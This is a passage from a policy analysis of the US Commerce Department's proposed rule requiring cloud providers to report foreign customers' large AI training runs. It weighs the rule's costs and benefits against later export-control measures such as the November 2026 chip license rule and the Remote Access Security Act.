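Commerce also made a mistake in estimating its own costs. It assumed 500 notifications, each reviewed by two employees who would spend ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but Commerce printed $409,200, which is the cost of reviewing 200 notifications. Neither count matches the 929 companies that Commerce expected, elsewhere in its analysis, to certify their identity programs every year. Reviewing that many certifications would cost about $1.9 million. Commerce didn't say how many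 of the notifications, if any, would be training reports.

### Costs that Commerce left out

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce had greatly underestimated the cost of identity checks. It cited a 2022 survey that put banks' spending at $500 to $4,500 per customer review, compared with Commerce's estimate of $39. One of its members estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and possibly $1 million or more to set up an identity program. Commerce had estimated 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440.

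Bank reviews are an imperfect comparison, because banks must also investigate where a customer's money comes from. But using even the lowest bank figure would raise Commerce's high estimate for checking new accounts from $71.5 million to more than $900 million. Review costs are much less worrying for training reports, because a provider can easily afford a $4,500 review of a customer spending $140 million.

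Finding reportable customers would probably cost more than reporting them. Even in a year when it filed no reports, each large provider would need a question on its order forms, new contract terms, staff to follow up on unclear answers, and legal advice on the Stored Communications Act. Commerce could have estimated these costs by surveying the few companies able to host a reportable training run. BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted separate rules for identity checks and AI training, which would have forced the department to estimate the cost of each rule separately.

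Commerce put no dollar value on the benefits because it lacked the data. Its discussion of them covers data theft, espionage and attacks on critical industries, but not the training of AI models. By a rough calculation, the reports would justify Commerce's high cost estimate of $15.2 million if they reduced the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion by about 1.5 percentage points. At the low estimate, a reduction of 0.003 points would be enough. The reports would be easy to justify if processing were the only cost, but the calculation omits screening and lost business.

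### The case for reports

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) made the most detailed early case for having cloud companies report AI developers to the government. They were responding to a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them. They didn't want a ban on renting, because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas the government can't recall a chip after it's exported.

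Their scheme differed from Commerce's in its threshold and in which customers providers would report. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4, which outside researchers have put at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the later interim threshold. They expected this to cover only "a handful" of models in 2023. Providers would check every customer above the threshold, including American ones, but would report only those that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than leading models need.

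Commerce would have received a report on every foreign customer above the threshold and on no domestic ones. Providers would not have had to judge which customers were dangerous, a judgment that officials with access to intelligence can make better.

The main benefit of either scheme is early warning. If a laboratory trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 97 days and the provider reported it on day 15, officials would have 82 days to find out who the customer was, ask to test the model, and warn the companies most likely to be attacked. They would gain less from a report on a well-known laboratory that planned to publish its model anyway. A report would be most useful if it revealed a developer officials had never heard of, or a known one training a model in secret.

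The reports could also help investigators after a cyberattack, because each would connect a training run with a name, a payment method and a set of internet addresses. But investigators would first have to work out which model the attacker had used, which may be impossible from the traces left on a victim's network. If the developer had published the model's weights, the report would identify the developer but not the attacker.

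Reports could also be a basis for stronger measures later. Egan and Heim wanted Commerce to require a license for renting large amounts of computing to organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face export restrictions. Providers can't enforce such a requirement without knowing their customers. CSET, the Georgetown center where Feldgoise and Dohmen work, similarly commented that controls on Chinese use of US clouds would depend heavily on how well providers identified customers. Officials might also learn from a report that a known hacking group had rented a cluster. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Commerce could then use its special measures against the account.

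Some commenters supported the proposal. In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), the Center for AI Policy judged that it would somewhat reduce attacks and improve the government's knowledge of how customers use clouds. But the center worried that Commerce would mostly examine providers' written procedures, so it wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of real cases every year. It also wanted reports on foreign customers whose cloud use could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

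The history of banking supports the center's concern about enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Random sampling of identity checks would therefore be useful, but sampling would work less well for training reports because a provider might have no cases to sample.

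BSA was more cautious. It agreed that know-your-customer requirements could help the government see where developers were training AI, as long as Commerce aimed them at the most capable models.

### The case against reports

The most common objection was that only honest customers would identify themselves. The trade groups argued in their joint letter that attackers were unlikely to give their real names and that a requirement to do so would not deter them. Voci added that attackers use prepaid cards and temporary internet connections, and often steal a legitimate user's login to appear American.

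The critics also cited a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the committee as concluding that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. This is good evidence against the identity checks, but the committee was considering small, short-lived accounts and wrote before President Biden ordered the training reports.

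Hiding is much harder for a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips. A few prepaid cards would not cover the bill, and the owner of a stolen account would soon notice a charge for millions of dollars. A hostile government could still set up a front company, but it would need money, staff and a plausible reason for wanting the chips. Such a government might find it easier to use a cloud provider that had no duty to report.

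When Commerce announced the rule, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it put foreign malicious cyber actors "on notice," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That warning might deter them from using American clouds, but it would also prompt them to go elsewhere, and Commerce would then learn nothing about their training.

Feldgoise and Dohmen made a more basic objection, that Commerce had not explained why it was more important to watch the training of large models than their use. Criminals can use models that others have trained, and Feldgoise and Dohmen cited some who had used Meta's openly available Llama 2. They thought Commerce might target attacks more precisely by looking for dangerous models running on US clouds, if that was technically feasible. This would address the more common threat, but Commerce would have to monitor customers much more closely than by counting their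 chips.

The training reports might also drive away honest customers. Voci warned that they would weaken trust in American providers, alienate allies and push customers to less secure foreign clouds. In its letter, the Chamber pointed out that some European governments were already supporting policies likely to exclude US clouds, and that new American demands for data would strengthen their case. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The company had proposed know-your-customer checks for advanced AI in 2023, so it did not oppose the whole idea.

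Egan and Heim accepted that the United States would have difficulty acting alone. They still expected a US-only scheme to matter because American companies dominated cloud computing. But they warned that over time it could push customers who valued privacy toward countries with weaker rules.

If one customer moved a $140 million contract abroad to avoid having its training run reported to the US government, the provider's lost revenue would be about nine times Commerce's high estimate of the cost of processing all the reports. The actual loss would be smaller, because the provider could rent the chips to someone else, and quickly if chips were scarce. If the foreign cloud charged 10 percent more, the customer would pay an extra $14 million to avoid the report. A company with a valuable secret might pay that, but many others probably wouldn't.

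### Where foreign developers train

Foreign developers have used US clouds for large training runs. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. In February 2024 Microsoft agreed to supply the French company Mistral with computing for training. The Information, a technology news site, reported that year that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. Commerce would have been most likely to receive a report on a customer like ByteDance, though perhaps not if an American subsidiary had signed the contract.

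Other Chinese customers of US clouds were far smaller. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon's cloud to use restricted Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, that sum would buy about 2 × 10^22 operations on H100s, or one five-thousandth of the interim threshold.

Some American companies also rent out machines abroad. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described ByteDance as a major customer of Oracle's data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Whether Oracle would have had to report a training run there might depend on whether the American parent or a foreign subsidiary owned the machines.

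Much of the newer evidence concerns foreign companies that buy American chips and rent them out. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, typically leased from non-Chinese owners. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on about 300 rented servers. It also reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought. The largest case it described was a plan, reported in March 2026, for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud.

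Other developers use their own machines. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in China. Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips in 2025. Neither company had an American cloud provider that could report the training.

The table estimates how long some of these clusters would take to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. It assumes that the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each.

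| Developer | Chips | Operator of the machines | Time to reach 10^26 | US provider to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | 4,096 A100s | Amazon | 6 years | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | 4 years | No |
| Chinese company in Malaysia | about 2,400 | Malaysian data center | 3 years | Apparently not |
| INF Tech | about 2,300 Blackwells | Indosat | 18 months | Apparently not |
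| ByteDance (planned) | about 36,000 B200s | Aolani Cloud | 36 days | Apparently not |

These cases make the critics' warning that reporting would drive customers away more believable, though they don't establish it. A customer who wanted to avoid a report in 2024 might have struggled to find a large enough foreign cluster. By 2026, at least one company had apparently found a foreign operator planning a cluster that could cross the interim threshold in little more than a month. The duty never took effect, however, and there is no well-known case of a developer leaving a US cloud because of the proposal. Chinese companies also had other reasons to train in Southeast Asia, above all to use chips they couldn't import.

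### How many reports Commerce would have received

US cloud providers would probably have filed no reports on completed foreign runs in 2024 or 2025 under the interim threshold. No foreign model is known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the known foreign clusters would have taken years to perform that many.

Any estimate of the number of reports in 2026 depends on training runs that developers haven't disclosed. If three foreign runs crossed the threshold and one used a US cloud, Commerce would get one report. If ten crossed it and half used US clouds, Commerce would get five reports, or ten if an American reseller and its American supplier both reported each run. Zero to two reports seems most likely, because the biggest foreign developers can train elsewhere and the cluster condition would exclude some slower runs.

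This estimate could be badly wrong. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many foreign customers rent tens of thousands of chips. If Commerce required a report whenever a rental "could" result in a large enough training run, it would also receive reports on customers who were only running finished models. And if a foreign subsidiary counted as a customer of its parent, Google might have to report training it carried out for Google DeepMind's British company. Either reading could produce more reports than all the independent foreign laboratories would together.

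The number of reports would probably have grown. Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above the threshold by 2030. If a quarter of those were foreign and a fifth of the foreign ones used US clouds, Commerce would have received about ten reports in total by then.

With so few reports, each one would be expensive. If Commerce received one a year, processing it would cost $25,525 even by the department's low estimate, before any screening costs. Officials could take a year without reports as a sign that large foreign training runs were happening elsewhere, but it could also mean that providers hadn't asked their customers what they were doing.

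A lower threshold would produce more reports, but it would also make it easier for customers to move their training abroad. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 operations would have covered Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24. But the 300 rented servers in Malaysia could perform 2.5 × 10^24 operations in about a month, and a few hundred servers are much easier to find outside the United States than 36,000 B200s.

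## Other rules aimed at foreign training on US chips

In November 2026, BIS began to require a license for advanced chips that a data center will use to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule targets rented clusters in Southeast Asia, and it is stronger than a reporting duty because it can stop a training run. However, it apparently doesn't cover chips inside the United States, which the provider report would have covered best. Another 2024 proposal would have required AI developers to report their own training runs, but it would have applied only to US persons.

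| Rule | Who acts | What triggers it | Whose training counts | Reported or stopped? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider report (January 2024) | US cloud provider | Knowledge that a deal could train a reportable model | Any foreign person's | Reported | Proposed only |
| Developer report (September 2024) | AI developer or cluster owner | A run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | US persons' | Reported | Proposed only |
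| Training guidance (May 2025) | Chip exporters and US persons | Knowledge that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Stopped, unless BIS grants a license | Guidance on existing rules |
| Chip license (November 2026) | Chip exporters and foreign data centers | Computing above a set amount | Companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Stopped, unless BIS grants a license | In force |
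| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce would choose | Commerce would choose | Foreign persons whom Commerce chose | Commerce could require licenses | Passed by the House only |

### Reports from developers

BIS published the developer proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, under a different part of Executive Order 14110. The proposal would have required companies to notify BIS each quarter of any training run or computing cluster above the order's thresholds. Each notice would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

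The developer would describe its training, its protection of the weights, and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could find software flaws and write exploits for them. This information is much closer to what Commerce wanted to know about cyberattacks than anything in the provider report. A developer also knows how many operations it has used. Because it would be reporting on itself, the Stored Communications Act would not block the disclosure. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information on the industries that supply national defense, would also have clearly protected the reports as confidential.

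The quarterly notice would reach BIS earlier than a cloud provider's report in some cases and later in others. If a laboratory decided in June to start training in October, BIS would learn of it from the notice for the quarter ending in June, months before a cloud provider had anything to report. If the laboratory decided in July and started at once on 101,000 H100s, it could finish in August, but the notice for that quarter would not be due until after September. A cloud provider that knew of the plan would have reported it within 15 days.

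The proposal would have given BIS almost no information about foreign developers, though. Suppose a company in Seoul rents those 101,000 chips from a cloud company in Virginia. The Virginia company would have to report that it has the cluster, where it is and how powerful it is, but not who is renting it. The Seoul company would have no duty to report its own training because it isn't a US person.

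If the Seoul company used a Delaware subsidiary, the result would be reversed. The subsidiary is a US person, so it would have to report its own training run, but the cloud provider might treat its account as wholly American and report nothing. The same applies to an American contractor that trains a model for a foreign client. The developer report would therefore have closed some of the gaps in the provider report's definition of a foreign customer, although a front company set up to hide a foreign laboratory would presumably have given false information in both reports.

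BIS could have tried to extend the developer report to foreign companies, since the passage of the Defense Production Act that it quoted allows demands for information from "any person". But the act concerns American industry's ability to support national defense, and BIS justified the reports by the military's need for reliable AI models from US companies. A foreign company that sells nothing to the Pentagon fits that purpose poorly, and BIS would have few ways to make it report.

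BIS does not appear to have issued a final version, and Order 14110, which called for one, has been revoked. The legal basis is still stronger than the provider report's, because BIS traced its power to collect the information to an older order, Executive Order 13603, which delegates powers under the Defense Production Act. The revocation of Order 14110 did not affect that delegation. As long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the act in force, BIS could probably demand such information again without a new order. It already did so once, in a mandatory survey sent to developers on January 26, 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal.

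### Licenses for chips that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company already needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, even at its own office in Singapore. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this requirement predates the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule and survived the decision not to enforce that rule. BIS (2026) added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they had. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could therefore rent them from companies that were able to buy them.

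Renting was legal because BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and judges that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS still does not treat the rental as an export, but it controls the chips and asks how the data center receiving them will use them.

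The rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counted more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

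Computing is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control score that multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The cluster test in Order 14110 required about 101,000 H100s at the same 16-bit speed, or 133 times as many as the license threshold. With Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, the license threshold is about 330 chips.

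At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could do the estimated pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. So a reporting threshold would have had to be roughly as low as the 2026 one to cover the Chinese models that had done well on hacking tests. The 2026 threshold is still a little high, because a company just below it could train a model the size of Kimi K2 in about 117 days without a license. Training Kimi K3 would take the same company well over two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

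All of the large rentals journalists have described in Southeast Asia would exceed the threshold. The 300 servers in Malaysia would be at about three times the threshold if they held eight H100s each. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would be at about seven times the threshold if they were B200s, and the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance would be at more than 100 times.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. The 2023 test counted only machines in one data center, a weakness this wording addresses by making it much harder to split a training run to stay below the threshold. A laboratory that wanted 30,000 H100s would have to spread them over about 40 unlinked data centers to keep each one below the threshold.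 No developer is known to have trained a model at that scale across 40 sites without close links between them.

It is less clear whether to add different customers' computing together. Suppose a data center rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Together they use 15.8 million TPP, but each uses less than a seventh of the threshold. Wiley describes the threshold as computing supplied to "an entity", which suggests that each customer counts separately. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", which favors adding them together, as does the word "aggregate" in the threshold. If they are added together, the rule covers many small customers who couldn't jointly train a large model. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to calculate the total among the issues most worth raising with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

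According to Johnson, BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into effect without first asking for comments. With a similar power, Commerce would have avoided the dispute over how it planned to set its 2024 threshold. BIS can presumably lower the 12,000,000 figure just as quickly if training becomes more efficient.

### What the seller and the data center must know

The exporter must have "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, the same standard that the cloud proposal borrowed. But it needs to know only where the customer or its parent has its headquarters and how much computing the customer will get, which is less than a cloud provider would have had to know under section 7.308. Whether the chips train a model or run a finished one doesn't matter, so the power readings and network traffic that might distinguish the two are mostly irrelevant.

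An exemption makes them relevant again. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because its TikTok app depends on recommendations, but it also trains language models. A data center operator that rents ByteDance 5,000 chips for recommendations would need a way to tell whether the company had moved them to other work, but may have only a promise in the contract to rely on.

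A company's headquarters are usually easier to identify than its beneficial owner, and a headquarters test is harder to avoid by incorporating elsewhere. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as a US person under the cloud proposal, but its Chinese parent still matters under section 744.24. As the law firms describe it, the rule doesn't seem to cover a company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore if it has no parent and is really headquartered there. Johnson quotes BIS as expecting "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control, which suggests that officials would examine such a company closely.

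A chip seller often can't know who will rent the chips, because the data center may not have signed any customers yet. BIS therefore covered later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and then decides to supply a large amount of computing to a Chinese laboratory, that change needs a license. This applies even if the operator was not a party to the original sale. BIS also ruled out the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the license requirement.

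This is hard to enforce against a foreign operator, because BIS can't easily inspect a data center in Johor and the operator has every reason to keep a good customer. BIS can mainly threaten to cut off the supply of new chips, which is serious only for a company that expects to keep buying from Nvidia. Stan reports that BIS also threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, possibly with import restrictions.

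Data centers that were already supplying significant computing to these customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", an odd sanction for missing a legal requirement. BIS may have chosen it because many of these arrangements were lawful when the chips were shipped, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of past deployments "contestable".

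The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. It has an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, which requires monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company could use the exclusion to bring chips into its data center in Johor, Malaysia. The exclusion seems to apply only to this country-by-country requirement, so the company would still need a license under section 744.24 to rent more than the threshold amount to ByteDance. BIS would learn from the monthly reports where the chips had gone, but little about what anyone was training on them.

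A license application should tell BIS who the customer is and roughly how much computing it wants. That is much of what a provider would report, and BIS gets it before the customer gets the chips. But the application need not include the size or dates of any training run. If BIS refuses the license, or the data center turns the customer away rather than apply for one, officials learn nothing about any model the customer then trains on Huawei chips. Section 744.24 doesn't apply to customers from France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, however large the run.

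BIS could recover some of this information by granting licenses on condition that the data center report large training runs. Other licenses already carry conditions about remote access. Under a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, the buyer must check its customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Requiring reports of training runs would be no more intrusive than that.

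### Chips in American data centers

The license requirement probably does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips already in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Under the regulations, exporting a chip means sending it out of the United States, and reexporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the chip's use or user within one foreign country. A cloud company that buys chips for its Virginia data center and rents them to a customer in Beijing does none of these, because the chips stay in Virginia and, under BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, computing delivered over a network is not an export.

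The license requirement does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. A license has to permit some transaction, and for a data center in Virginia there is no export or transfer to permit. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also described the problem as remote access through data centers "in third countries", a phrase that would not normally include the United States. However, Stan describes the requirement as applying to "any data centre, anywhere", and the 90-day provision, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, refers to data centers already serving these customers without saying where they are.

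ByteDance needs someone to get a license before it can use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, but section 744.24 would apparently let it rent the same chips in Virginia without one. One argument for the difference is that American officials can subpoena a provider in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer, which they can't easily do in Malaysia. Egan and Heim defended renting over exporting on much the same grounds, but they assumed that the provider would tell the government who its largest customers were. No rule now requires providers to do so routinely.

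The November rule may therefore have made the missing provider report more useful than it would have been in 2024, when Chinese companies could easily use data centers in Southeast Asia instead. If licenses become hard to get, some of these companies may turn to American data centers, and a provider report would be the most direct way for Commerce to find out. Others will probably decide that renting from an American provider is too risky and use Chinese chips.

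BIS came closest to controlling training inside the United States with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the worldwide chip rule that it never enforced. That rule would have required a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. A foreign laboratory could have trained a model on an American cloud but might have needed permission to export its weights. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that BIS added a warning sign about model weights to help US IaaS providers. The license requirement would have applied at the end of training, when officials could in principle have tested the model, but it would not have covered a developer that kept its model on American servers and used it from there. The November rule removed this requirement.

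### The 2025 guidance and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS's May 2025 guidance on training for companies from embargoed countries is narrow, but it is the only existing control that could clearly apply to a data center in Virginia. It covers support from US persons wherever they are, and renting out computing can count as support. It sets no minimum number of chips or operations, so in principle it covers small training runs as well as large ones.

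However, the license requirement covers only models that the provider knows are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't cover a criminal group training a model to break into banks. It probably doesn't cover a commercial laboratory that trains a good general model and publishes the weights either, even if spies later use the model. BIS also receives no routine reports under the guidance, only license applications. A company that asks a few questions, gets plausible answers and goes ahead has nothing to file. Under the proposed reporting rule, providers would have reported both the criminal group and the laboratory, if the training runs were large enough and the providers knew of them.

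Congress has considered giving Commerce the power that BIS lacked in 2009. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let Commerce control foreign persons' use of American technology over a network as it controls shipments of that technology. Commerce could then require a license for a foreign customer to rent chips even when the chips are in Virginia. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and passed another by a large majority in January 2026. That bill went to the Senate and does not appear to have become law. The design of the November rule also suggests that it has not, since BIS would have had little need to regulate rentals through controls on the chips if it could have regulated them directly.

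Even if the bill passed, providers would have no duties under it until Commerce wrote rules. Commerce could cover many countries or few, and could set any threshold. If it only required licenses for Chinese customers, it would close the gap in Virginia but would not learn of large training runs by companies from other countries. It could also offer a general license to everyone who reported their training, which would restore something much like section 7.308 under a statute written for the purpose.
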